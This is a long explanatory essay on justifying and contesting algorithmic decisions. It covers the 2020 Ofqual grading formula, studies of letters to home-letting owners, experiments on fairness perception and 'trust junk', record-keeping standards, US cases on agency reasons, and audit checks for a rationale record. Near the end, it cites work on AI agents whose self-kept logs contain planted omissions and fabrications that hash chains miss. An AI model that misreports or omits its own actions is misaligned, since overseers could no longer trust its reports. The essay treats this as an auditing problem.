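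Huynh and colleagues tried this on simulated credit card applications and school admissions, with help from a credit agency and a local education authority. Once the software was ready, each sentence in the school explanations took about two hours of work. Twelve staff at the two organisations gave mostly very positive feedback, but this group did not include the parents and borrowers who would receive the explanations. The researchers avoided generative AI because legally required explanations must not contain invented statements.

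In the invented city, such a tool could fill in the owner's street, the date of the visit, the number of inspections and the reviewer's name. It could also select the rationale record that was in force on the day of the decision, in case the rationale has since changed. But it can't supply a reason that nobody recorded. A person has to write the sentence beginning "We use it because", and the software will repeat any mistake in that sentence in every letter.

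### England's exam grades in 2020

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, published the reasons for its grading system's design in great detail, and had to abandon the system within days. In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual had to find another way to award grades, including for the A levels that decide many university places. For each subject, it asked schools to submit the grade each student would probably have got and a ranking of the students.

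Ofqual didn't want to rely on the teachers' grades alone, because it wanted a grade in 2020 to be worth the same as in other years. The A-level grades schools submitted were about 12 percentage points higher than the previous year's results. Ofqual therefore used each school's past results to work out how many of each grade the school should get. It consulted the public on this approach in April, received more than 12,000 responses, and announced its decisions in May. On 13 August, when students got their A-level results, it published a 319-page report with the formula, its reasons and the other methods it had tested.

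For each grade, the core of the formula was

*P* = (1 − *r*)*C* + *r*(*C* + *q* − *p*)

*P* is the share of a school's students who should get the grade in a subject, and *C* is the share who got it in recent years. *q* is the share predicted from this year's students' earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for the school's past students, and *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were available. The formula simplifies to *P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

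Suppose that 20% of a school's past students got an A in history, and that earlier results predict 30% for this year's students and 25% for the past ones. If *r* is 1, the school gets 20 + 30 − 25 = 25% As. In a class of 40 with no higher grades to award, the ten students whom the teachers ranked highest would get an A. The eleventh would get a B, even if her teachers were sure she deserved an A. (Ofqual also made a national adjustment, which this example leaves out.)

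Small classes were an exception. Ofqual reasoned that past results are too erratic to predict the grades of a handful of students. In classes of up to about five, it used the teachers' grades alone, and in classes of about five to 15, it gave them some weight. The reasoning was statistically defensible, but the teachers' grades were more generous, and small classes are more common in private schools.

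The model lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had submitted, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. The exception for small classes probably explains part of this difference. In its own analysis, Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

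Students objected that their grades depended on how other people had done at their school in earlier years. If nobody there had recently got the top grade in a subject, an outstanding student might have no chance of it. Statisticians who read the report noticed that Ofqual had tested the model's accuracy with rankings taken from the real 2019 exam results, because it had no teachers' rankings for that year. This probably made the model look more accurate than it was.

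Students protested. Only schools could appeal a grade, on limited grounds such as wrong data, and students couldn't contest their place in the ranking. Scotland had already dropped a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August, Ofqual announced that students would get their teachers' grade if it was higher than the model's. In England, the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from 27.6% under the model to 38.1%. It had been 25.2% in 2019.

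Publication made the argument better informed. Outsiders could use the formula and the rule on small classes to show within days how a technical exception had favoured some schools, which no student could have discovered from her own grade. It's much less clear that publication caused the withdrawal, since the protests began when the grades came out and few protesters are likely to have read all 319 pages.

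Publication also did not persuade people to accept the results. Many students did not think keeping national standards steady was worth an undeserved B, which fits Kolarova and Schmude's condition that people must share the institution's aims. Good reasons for the system as a whole also gave an individual student no way to get her own grade corrected.

Ofqual also published the full details late. A committee of MPs had called on it in July to publish the model immediately, but it waited until results day. By July, schools could no longer adjust their grades and rankings to suit the formula, because they had submitted them by 12 June. Earlier publication would have given outsiders a month to examine the exception for small classes before it affected anyone. The invented city could publish its comparison of the three options, including the needless visits on the ten streets, before it sends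 out the first inspector.

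## Testing whether the explanation helps people

The city's letter gives the owner a reason, two alternatives and the name of someone to write to. Before sending it to everyone, the city could test it on people who let their homes. The simplest test would be to ask them whether the letter is clear and fair, though people could rate it well on both and still be unable to get a bad decision changed.

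### Five things to measure

A test of an explanation can measure at least five outcomes, and most of them can improve even if the explanation helps no one.

| Outcome | What the city could ask or count | How it could rise without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can the owner say why the city uses her street? | She repeats a bad reason correctly and doesn't notice that it is bad |
| Perceived fairness | Does she rate the process as fair? | The inspector has just cleared her |
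| Trust | Does she think the model is reliable? | The letter is long and full of figures |
| Willingness to contest | Does she object, or say that she would? | The letter annoys her, or makes objecting very easy |
| Success in contesting what deserves it | Does she object to a flawed decision or design, and does the city correct it? | The reviewer upholds every objection, good or bad |

More trust isn't always better. If the street code reflects only where inspectors used to go, a good explanation should make the owner trust the model less.

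Success is the hardest of the five to achieve because it depends heavily on things outside the letter. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes contesting a decision as a series of stages, each dependent on the one before. People may get an explanation but no evidence to check it against. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or an appeal in which the reviewer has no clear criteria. They may even win and gain nothing because the bureau admits its error but doesn't update the record. The owner could fully understand what the letter says about her street and still fail because she can't see the inspection records.

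### What people who let their homes wanted to know

The interviews for which Yurrita and colleagues wrote the information sheet about Amsterdam's system come closest to the owner's case. In July and August 2023, they interviewed 21 people online for about an hour each. All had let out their homes for short stays. Nine of the homes were in the Netherlands, seven in Spain, and the rest in the United States, Portugal, Germany and Canada. The researchers selected seven people each with low, medium and high AI literacy, because earlier studies had found that AI literacy affects what people want to know.

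Each participant read three documents adapted to their own city. The first was a fictional news item that introduced the system. The second was a letter stating that the city had found their home to be illegally let. It was a first warning, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750, and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The third was the information sheet, which covered the system's purpose, its data, the type of model and the factors behind the decision. Participants read it last so that the researchers could find out whether it changed what they wanted to contest.

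All 21 participants most wanted to know why the system had flagged them. They needed to know whether they had broken a rule or the city had made a mistake before they could do anything about it. They couldn't tell from the sheet's list of weighted factors, which had "Street code +3.87" at the top. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one participant said. This is closer to asking for a charge and the evidence behind it than for a feature attribution. Many also wanted to know which policy the decision was based on.

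Interest in the system depended on what people already knew. Those with low AI literacy mostly didn't want to know how it worked, because they couldn't see how to use that in an objection. People with medium literacy asked about the data, which they connected with bias and privacy, and so did highly literate people with no background in fairness. Many of them were unsure what they would do with the answers. The people interested in how the city had developed the system mostly had experience in AI fairness. Only two of the 21 participants are listed as working on AI from that perspective, so this finding may rest on very few people.

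People's circumstances mattered too. Someone with a licence could produce it, but someone who had never let the home would struggle to prove that, as would an innocent owner in the invented city. Some participants began to question the system as well as its result only when they imagined having to prove they had never let the home.

These interviews are good evidence that a city shouldn't open its letter with a history of the design. They are weaker evidence that people would ignore a design reason that bears on their own case, because the sheet, like Amsterdam's register entry, didn't explain why the system used the street or the report's anonymity. A few participants admitted that they wouldn't have looked at the sheet if the interview hadn't required it, but some raised concerns about the system only after reading it.

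The study has other limits. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers found some of them through personal contacts. None of the participants had received a real warning. The letter followed Dutch procedure, although 12 of the 21 homes were in other countries. Interviews like these can show the range of things people want, but not how common each wish is among people who let homes.

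### Help from other people

Participants generally wanted to clear up their own case individually, but they thought a challenge to the system would work better if a group made it. One said that if more people got the same letter, they could form a consortium to discredit the system, but that someone who was the only one in their social circle to get it wouldn't start by doing that. A group could compare cases, spot repeated errors and find an expert to lead it. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions on their behalf.

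Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision is cooperative work, and that designers should stop treating it as purely individual. They suggest that public bodies could help pay for groups of affected people, as long as the groups stay independent of the organisation that makes the decisions. They also want explanations with different levels of detail for different readers. They acknowledge that public bodies may not have the staff to provide all the human contact participants asked for.

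Participants agreed that correcting the system's mistakes wasn't their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. In Huang and Grote's somewhat different account, the affected person has to detect the error in her own decision, while developers and authorities have to show that the model as a whole is reliable. Under either view, the city would be responsible for discovering that its street code was biased. The owner's letter would be a backup in case the city had missed the bias.

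### Kim's loan

Interviews can't show whether an explanation causes people to think differently, but an experiment can. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a story about Kim, whose bank had used an AI system to reject a loan application. Each participant read one of 24 versions, chosen at random. The versions varied in four ways:

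- whether Kim received an explanation
- whether a bank employee checked the decisions about which the system was unsure
- whether Kim could appeal, and how
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

The explanation gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. It was therefore an outcome explanation and gave no reasons for the bank's design choices.

Explanations clearly improved people's opinion of the information Kim had received. They accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that was not due to the other factors. The right to appeal improved people's opinion of the procedure, accounting for about 14% on the same measure. The experiment found no evidence that the employee's check made any difference. In a later study, reported in Yurrita Semperena's (2025) dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards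 Contestable AI Systems*, human involvement did make decisions seem fairer. People's views of that involvement also depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from, which are again facts about the process and not reasons for it.

The procedure ratings included two questions about Kim's influence. Answers ran from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), and the averages were:

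| Statement | No appeal | Kim can object and add information | A different person decides afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, but on average people still disagreed that Kim had a say. The researchers had also expected explanations to change how much the right to appeal mattered, since it is hard to appeal a decision without knowing the grounds for it. They found no sign of this effect, and their analysis favoured its absence by about 13 to 1. If the bank had measured only what people thought of the information, it would have counted the explanation as a success.

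The experiment also gives some evidence that ordinary people care about design. In a preliminary survey of 58 people, Yurrita and colleagues asked what they would contest about a refused loan, and 28 mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights. In the main experiment, 51 of the 134 people who saw an explanation wanted to know more about the process or the system, while 23 warned that more information could be hard to follow. These people were commenting on someone else's loan, which may make it easier to take an interest in the system than it is for people who imagine facing a €21,750 penalty themselves.

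The experiment's results concern how fair a process looks to an observer. Nobody in the experiment contested a decision, and Kim's case contained no planted error for readers to find.

### Passing and failing

The researchers wrote about Kim instead of telling participants that they themselves had been refused a loan, because people's own results strongly affect their judgment. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had measured this effect on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They told workers that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Participants read how the organisation had developed the algorithm and saw its error rates for different groups. They then submitted their worker ID and were told whether they had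 passed. The researchers had assigned the results at random, and told everyone so at the end.

In the analysis of 579 people, a person's own failure lowered their fairness rating by about 1.0 point on a 7-point scale. Learning that the algorithm was biased lowered it by about 0.4 points, less than half as much, even though the biased version made errors for 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men.

The descriptions of the development process had little effect on the ratings. They differed in who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or rules written by experts, whether staff reviewed its decisions, and whether the organisation published details about it. None of these factors had a significant effect by itself, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

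This is discouraging for anyone hoping process information will make a system seem fairer, but the experiment tested only bare facts. A participant might learn that the organisation had outsourced the algorithm, but not why. In the "high transparency" version, people read that the organisation published the algorithm's features and accuracy, but did not see the published information. The owner's letter gives her a reason and test results, so it may well affect her differently.

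Two of the facts did change how people reacted to bias. Bias lowered the fairness rating by about one point more if an outside company had built the algorithm, and by about half a point more if the organisation published details. The second result could easily be chance, because it only just reached statistical significance and was one of ten such combinations that Wang and colleagues tested. If it is real, it is encouraging, because it suggests that openness made people less forgiving of a bad system.

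Because passing or failing has a large effect on fairness ratings, the city's own test has to compare people who got the same result. If the city introduced a new letter in a month when inspectors cleared more owners, the ratings would probably rise even if the letter was no better than the old one.

### Accurate facts and misplaced trust

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, came close to comparing a flawed system with a sound one. They designed explanations that answered questions about a system's training data, such as who had collected it, whom it covered and what errors it contained. After interviewing 17 people about a first version, they showed 27 participants an improved version for four imaginary systems. Two of the systems, one that advised on bail and one that recognised facial expressions, had training data with obvious problems, such as small and unbalanced samples.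 The other two, which assessed university applicants and identified speakers by voice, had data that looked reasonably balanced.

Participants appropriately trusted the systems with balanced data more than those with problems, and rated them as fairer. Median trust was 31 versus 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, and median fairness was 22.5 versus 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. Experts in machine learning and beginners didn't differ significantly. Participants found explanations that revealed a problem about as informative as those that didn't.

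However, the problems always appeared in the same two systems. People may distrust an algorithm that advises on bail more than one that identifies voices, whatever data it uses. The study would have been more informative if it had shown half the participants flawed data for the bail system and the other half sound data. It also had no group without explanations, relied on self-reported trust, and gave participants facts about the data but not the reasons for choosing it.

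In the interviews, 22 of the 27 said that the content of the explanations had affected their trust. The other five trusted the systems more simply because someone had provided an explanation. This reaction worries Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026). *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* tested whether accurate but irrelevant information can make a terrible model look good.

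Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which American lawyers have to take. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass, regardless of grades. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background, including the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had supposedly developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The information was correct, but none of it showed how the model reached its predictions.

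The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two. Its wrong predictions were also more likely to match the model's. Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw the least. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in each of the other two. Nobody worked out exactly how the model decided.

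Correll and colleagues deliberately chose information that would hide the fault, so an honest explanation may do less damage. The groups were small, and of four questions about fairness and bias, only the one about race produced a significant difference. The participants were judging other people's prospects, not contesting a decision about themselves. But the study shows that a city could raise trust in a bad system without writing anything untrue. The study tested only the effect of facts. A reason that sounds sensible might have the same effect, but none of these studies tested that.

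### Comparing a flawed reason with a sound one

A machine-learning expert whom Anik and Bunt interviewed had the opposite worry, that a section on known problems with the data would make people complain whether or not the system was fair. These studies can't settle this, because none of them let people contest a decision and then checked whether their objections were justified.

The city could find out by running a test in which it knows the right answer. It would write two versions of the passage about the street code. Both would mention the tenants' complaint that some streets stand out only because inspectors keep going back, and they would differ in one sentence:

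- **Sound version:** "We tested this on 1,000 homes that we had picked by lot."
- **Flawed version:** "We tested this on 1,000 homes that our inspectors had picked."

Only the test on randomly chosen homes addresses the tenants' complaint, because the other test relies on the inspectors' own choices. The two versions are equally long and easy to read, so a difference in how people respond should come from the quality of the reason.

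Suppose that the city recruits volunteers who have let their homes. It asks all of them to imagine that an inspector has visited and the case is still open. Of these, 100 read the sound version and 100 read the flawed one. A further 100 get a letter with no reason for using the street, and 30 of them decide to contest. The city tries two drafts of the letter in this way, with new volunteers for each draft, and gets these invented results:

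| | Contest the flawed reason | Contest the sound reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 5 points |
| Draft B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 30 points |

Compared with the letter that gave no reason, draft A roughly doubled the number of complaints but did not help people tell the flawed design from the sound one. Draft B did help, as 20 more people contested the flawed design and 10 fewer contested the sound one. In a survey that measured only willingness to contest, draft A would have scored higher, with 115 complaints to draft B's 70.

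With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 14 points for draft A's difference and 13 for draft B's. Draft B therefore clearly helps. Draft A might help somewhat or not at all, and the city would need a larger test to find out.

The difference also affects the people who have to answer the complaints. Suppose the city sends 1,000 letters about various design choices, that one choice in ten is flawed, and that people respond as they did in the test. Draft A would produce 60 justified complaints and 495 unjustified ones, and draft B would produce 50 and 180. A city with plenty of reviewers might still choose draft A for the ten additional justified complaints. With few reviewers, the city could overlook justified complaints among the unjustified ones.

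The same comparison makes the other outcomes, such as trust, more useful. If trust is higher for the sound version than for the flawed one, the explanation is helping people judge. If trust rises equally for both, the letter may contain trust junk.

### From complaint to correction

People who contest a flawed reason may object on the wrong grounds or have a valid objection rejected, so counting them isn't enough to show that the explanation helps. The city should also ask participants to write out their objections, which makes contesting take some effort, as it does in real life. Suppose that 30 of the 50 people who contest the flawed version of draft B point out that the inspectors had picked the homes. The city then gives all the objections to a reviewer who doesn't know which version anyone read. If the reviewer upholds 24 of the 30, the letter and the review are both working fairly well.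 If the reviewer upholds only three, the city needs to fix its review procedure, and rewriting the letter again won't help.

The city needs several pairs of sentences with different flaws, because people might be good at spotting a biased test and bad at spotting a poor target or an arbitrary threshold. People who don't work for the city should agree beforehand on which versions are flawed, since the staff who made a choice may not see what is wrong with it. The test also depends on the stated reasons being true, which the city has to check separately.

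A test that makes everyone read the explanation will probably overstate its effect. In the interviews, some people said they would have skipped the information sheet, so the city should let participants ignore the longer note that accompanies its letter. Suppose only 10 of every 100 participants open the note, and 8 of those 10 contest when the design is flawed but only 1 does when it is sound. If 27 of the other 90 contest either way, the totals are 35 and 28. The note works very well for the people who read it, but the overall difference is only 7 percentage points.

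Since the interviewees expected to do better with help, the city could repeat the test with small groups of owners, or with advisers who read ten letters at once. If individuals can't tell the two versions apart but advisers can, paying for advisers would make more sense than continuing to simplify the letter.

A low average may also matter less for a flaw in the design than for a mistake in one person's file. If each reader has a 2% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 independent readers notices it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If that person objects and the city corrects the design, everyone else affected benefits, including people who never read the explanation. But if a clerk has typed 140 square metres instead of 40, the owner may be the only person who can notice the mistake.

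## Checking whether the recorded reason is true

The city's experiment tested whether owners could tell a sound reason from a flawed one, on the assumption that each letter was true. If the data team had written "picked by lot" about homes that inspectors chose, owners would have found the letter just as reassuring, so someone has to check the record behind it.

### Form, detail, truth and merit

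*Record Sufficiency*, a November 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Amadeus Brandes, distinguishes four easily confused properties. *Conformance* means that a record has the required form, with every box filled and no contradictory dates. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use. *Fidelity* means that the answers are true, so the people named did make the decision, on the evidence listed and for the reason stated. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right.

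The weak record of the street code conforms but isn't adequate. The full record meets both standards, but its fidelity depends on facts outside it, such as whether anyone tested option C on 3 March. Even if every word of it is true, the city may have been wrong to choose the street over the district.

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and faithful, and deliberately leaves out the merits, because a true record of a bad decision helps other people to find the mistake. An adequate record lets a reader explain the result, see its limits, repeat the decision (or see why she can't) and challenge it. From these four uses Brandes derives ten questions that a record should answer:

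1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does that status not establish?
8. What has to stay true for it to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't she repeat?
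10. Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it?

Brandes had single cases in mind, such as whether a photograph may appear in an advertising campaign, but most of the questions also suit design choices. The full street-code record does worst on the last two questions. It omits where the city keeps the code and data for the test, and it lists conditions for reopening the decision but not where to send an objection.

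### What software can catch

Brandes had earlier written a template for decision records that software can check. To see what such a check would miss, Brandes wrote three fictional records and made 164 altered copies, each with one defect. The software rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, each of which had a blank answer, a missing specialist field or two parts that didn't agree. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank.

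Three further checks looked for the defects the first had missed, for instance by flagging a record created more than 24 hours after the decision. Together the four checks caught all 164 copies. This was expected because the same person designed the checks and the defects, so the city can't use these figures to estimate how many faulty records a check would catch in practice.

The individual records that passed are better evidence. Five examples that came with the template passed every check. They covered subjects as different as labelling data and admitting software, yet all five had identical text about how to challenge the decision.

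Brandes also falsified a record on purpose. Three people had labelled an item, and one of them had disagreed with the other two. Brandes changed the record to show a unanimous decision. The false version passed all four checks and read well. One example is enough here, because a program that checks only the record can't distinguish a true entry from a false one of the same form. Comparing the record with the labelling platform's log would have exposed the change.

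In another fictional example, the record was true but the decision was wrong. Under the rule, a change to a clinical trial's main outcome was "material" if it came after patients had started to enrol. The system classed a change as material even though it was made before the trial began. The record listed both dates, so a careful reader could apply the rule and find the error.

### Reasons that online platforms gave

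Brandes used the statements of reasons under the EU's Digital Services Act as a test on records that other people had written. The public database's form has room for full answers to four of the ten questions: the material, the decider, the rule and the resulting restriction. It has room for partial answers to two more. It has no place for the other four: how to challenge the decision, why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, and whether anyone could repeat the decision.

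Brandes then examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb. The form has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule, but 18 statements had no such explanation in any of their free text. Most of these only restated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule at all. Only two statements had free text that touched on any of the four questions the form leaves out. One of the better statements named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use.

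Requiring an answer doesn't guarantee that it's true, and some entries were plainly wrong. One platform put "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that its staff didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the form would upload.

The count of 18 is less certain than these examples. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no other person graded them independently. A stricter reading, adopted after the model had read 13 of the statements, would raise the count to 24. The sample contains only 25 of the more than 4.7 billion statements in the database, and 23 of them came from a single day. The platforms may also have told the affected users more than they reported to the database.

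### Reasons that arrive late

American courts have long had to decide what to do when a government agency gives the reason for a decision late, or gives a false one. The basic rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The commission, which regulates the stock market, had approved a company's reorganisation but barred its managers from exchanging shares they had bought while the plans were pending. It relied on principles of fairness that it thought courts had already established, but the Supreme Court disagreed about what those principles required.

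The commission then argued that its own experience with reorganisations justified the order. The court refused to consider whether it did, because a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency acted on, even if the agency could have found better ones.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the country as children. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme, giving only one reason, that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, added policy reasons.

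The court disregarded the new reasons. An agency may elaborate on its original reason, or it may make a new decision for new reasons, but it can't attach new reasons to the old decision. Otherwise, the court held, challengers would have to chase "a moving target". The government objected that a new decision would be an empty formality, and Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented on this point, agreed. Duke's own explanation failed partly because she hadn't considered the obvious alternative of keeping the protection from deportation and ending only the benefits that came with it, such as permission to work.

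A reason can also be false when an agency gives it. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided that the next census would ask about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the evidence could reasonably support asking the question, but that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

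The government had left more than 12,000 pages of internal papers out of the official record, and these did much to discredit its stated reason. Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, and there was no sign in the papers that he was thinking of voting rights. His policy director saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". Staff approached two offices that had nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act before turning to the one that did. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter of request, and the Justice Department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. No single step was improper, but together they didn't fit the account of a routine request from another department. The court sent the decision back for a better explanation.

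The majority limited such inquiries. An agency may have unstated political motives, and a court needs a strong showing of bad faith before it looks into what officials were thinking. Four justices thought even this limited inquiry went too far. Justice Thomas objected that the court had never before overturned a decision solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. As WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reported, Justice Alito denied that judges could ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

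### What a private company could adopt

These rules bind American federal agencies. They don't require a bank to defend its five-year window on the grounds it first wrote down, and a rejected borrower will rarely get 12,000 pages of internal papers. A company also has more control over which papers exist than an agency does.

It could still adopt the rule about new reasons. If a team starts using the street code and compares it with the alternatives only 18 months later, the comparison can support a new decision to keep the street code from then on, but it can't be the reason for visits that inspectors made before the comparison.

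The census case is also a good reason to keep drafts, emails and failed tests, because the court would have learned very little from a polished memo. Anyone a company appoints to check its records needs the power to ask for papers the team didn't choose to show.

The court's tolerance of mixed motives makes sense for companies too. A data scientist may like the street code partly because it saves her a week's work. If the test results would have persuaded her anyway, a record that cites them isn't false, although a candid record would also mention the time saved.

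### People can be wrong about their own reasons

People can record a false reason without lying. In one experiment, people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes secretly substituted the other one. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, people pointed out only 13% of the swaps. In most of the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* adds that some of them cited features that only the face they had rejected had.

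The reasons people gave for swapped faces also sounded like their reasons for real choices. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes a comparison that found no significant difference in how certain, specific, emotional or complex the two sets of reasons were. Detail and confidence are therefore weak evidence that a stated reason was the actual reason for the choice, and much the same is true when an AI agent gives the reason.

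An explanation may even change what people believe. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly switched people's answers to a survey about morals, which produced a lasting change in their attitudes. If something similar happens at work, a team that writes down a tidy but inaccurate reason may come to believe it, and interviews two years later would then confirm the record despite the error.

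Other evidence suggests that people have some insight into how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people described how they had made a choice more accurately than observers could, although the observers also did fairly well. That doesn't prove that people can observe their own thinking. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* repeats an old warning from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people may describe their reasons correctly by inferring them from their behaviour or from a general theory of how people choose.

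A design team that argues for weeks and keeps notes probably knows its reasons better than someone who has just glanced at two faces. The danger of inventing a reason afterwards is greater with quick, habitual choices, such as replacing a missing value with the average. If someone asks about such a choice a year later, the data scientist will easily think of a good reason, but she may not have thought of it at the time.

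### Whether having to explain helps

The city might hope that staff will choose more carefully and report more honestly if they know they will have to explain themselves. Psychologists distinguish *process accountability*, answering for how one decided, from *outcome accountability*, answering for the result. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine laboratory experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference in performance between the two.

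Process accountability worked better than outcome accountability by 0.96 standard deviations in the three experiments with simple tasks, but worse by 0.48 in the six with complex tasks. Results varied widely within both groups. The complexity labels are also debatable, since the raters gave inventing ideas for a new product the lowest possible score for complexity. It's hard to say whether choosing a model's inputs would count as simple or complex.

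Other experiments are more encouraging about process accountability. *We Hold Ourselves Accountable* cites research in which teams shared more information and chose correctly more often if they expected to answer for how they decided. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments for someone else. Participants made fewer self-serving choices if they expected to explain how they had decided, but more if they had to account for the expected result.

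Timing also seems to matter. *Necessary conditions for sustainable water and sanitation service delivery in schools* summarises evidence that people put more effort into a decision if they know beforehand that they will have to answer for it, so the city should tell its data team about the records before the work starts. The paper also reports the criticism that process accountability can make people follow poor procedures blindly. But all this research concerns the quality of people's decisions, and the summaries don't report whether their explanations were true.

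The best evidence on how staff react to record-keeping comes from *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the change positive. One respondent said employees had become more serious about documenting what was relevant.

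But 23 of the 100 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing information en masse so that it met their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. That is a single account. Chappidi and colleagues also list falsifying records among the things people may do, but they don't report how many had seen it.

The 23% are people who had noticed resistance, so the figure doesn't mean that 23% of staff or records are dishonest. Some of the evasion was innocent, as when employees couldn't use the software. The survey covered all kinds of records, such as usage logs and customer details, and did not single out reasons for design choices. However, 47% said that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, which suggests one motive for slanting a record. The city could keep rationale records out of staff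 appraisals.

### Five checks on the street-code record

The city needs evidence other than what the data team wrote. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove a result about AI agents that also applies here. Suppose the team ran three tests and reported all of them. Now suppose instead that it also ran a fourth, which favoured the district over the street, and left it out. The record is the same in both cases, so someone who reads only that record can't tell which one happened.

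Digital signatures and hashes can show that nobody has altered the entries, but not that the entries are complete. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications in logs that the software running an AI agent kept about itself. A chain of hashes over those logs flagged none of the 28, while a log kept outside the software flagged them all.

For the street code, the outside evidence might include the code server's log, the IT department's list of every model the team trained, and old emails. The table lists five checks that use such evidence or bring in another person.

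| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the record's dates with the code history | A reason written after the choice took effect | A false reason written on the right day |
| Look for traces of the rejected options | Tests that nobody ran | A token test of an option that the team meant to reject |
| Rerun the comparison | Invented or miscopied figures, and results that depend on luck | A true result that had no influence on the choice |
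| Interview people who disagreed | Missing objections, and decisions made before the meeting | Anything they never knew or have forgotten |
| Give the record to an outside reader | Stock phrases, contradictions and misapplied rules | A specific and consistent falsehood |

**Dates.** According to the record, the team tested the three options on 3 March and decided on 14 March. Suppose code that used the street reached the server on 10 February. This might be harmless, since a team may build a draft before it compares alternatives, but the record should mention it. If a version that ranked live reports in February already used the street, the test can't be the original reason for using it. The checker should go by when the server received the code, because programmers can change the dates on their own commits.

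**Rejected options.** The IT department's list might show 40 training runs with the street, one with only the district and one with neither. The record is literally true, since the team tested all three options, but it spent weeks improving the first and barely tried the others. That uneven effort could account for the difference between 140 violations and 136. Someone should put the same effort into the other two options and compare all three again.

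A colleague from another department could repeat the comparison with ten random seeds. Suppose the model finds 137 to 142 violations with the street, 135 to 141 with the district and 126 to 131 with neither. The model clearly does better with the street than with neither, but the difference between street and district could be due to chance. This wouldn't mean that anybody lied. If the original figures fell far outside these ranges, however, the team would need to explain why.

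The colleague could also check whether the team used the same criterion elsewhere. According to the record, the team's first priority was finding violations. If the team rejected another input that same month even though it helped find more violations, that priority may not fully explain its decision to use this one.

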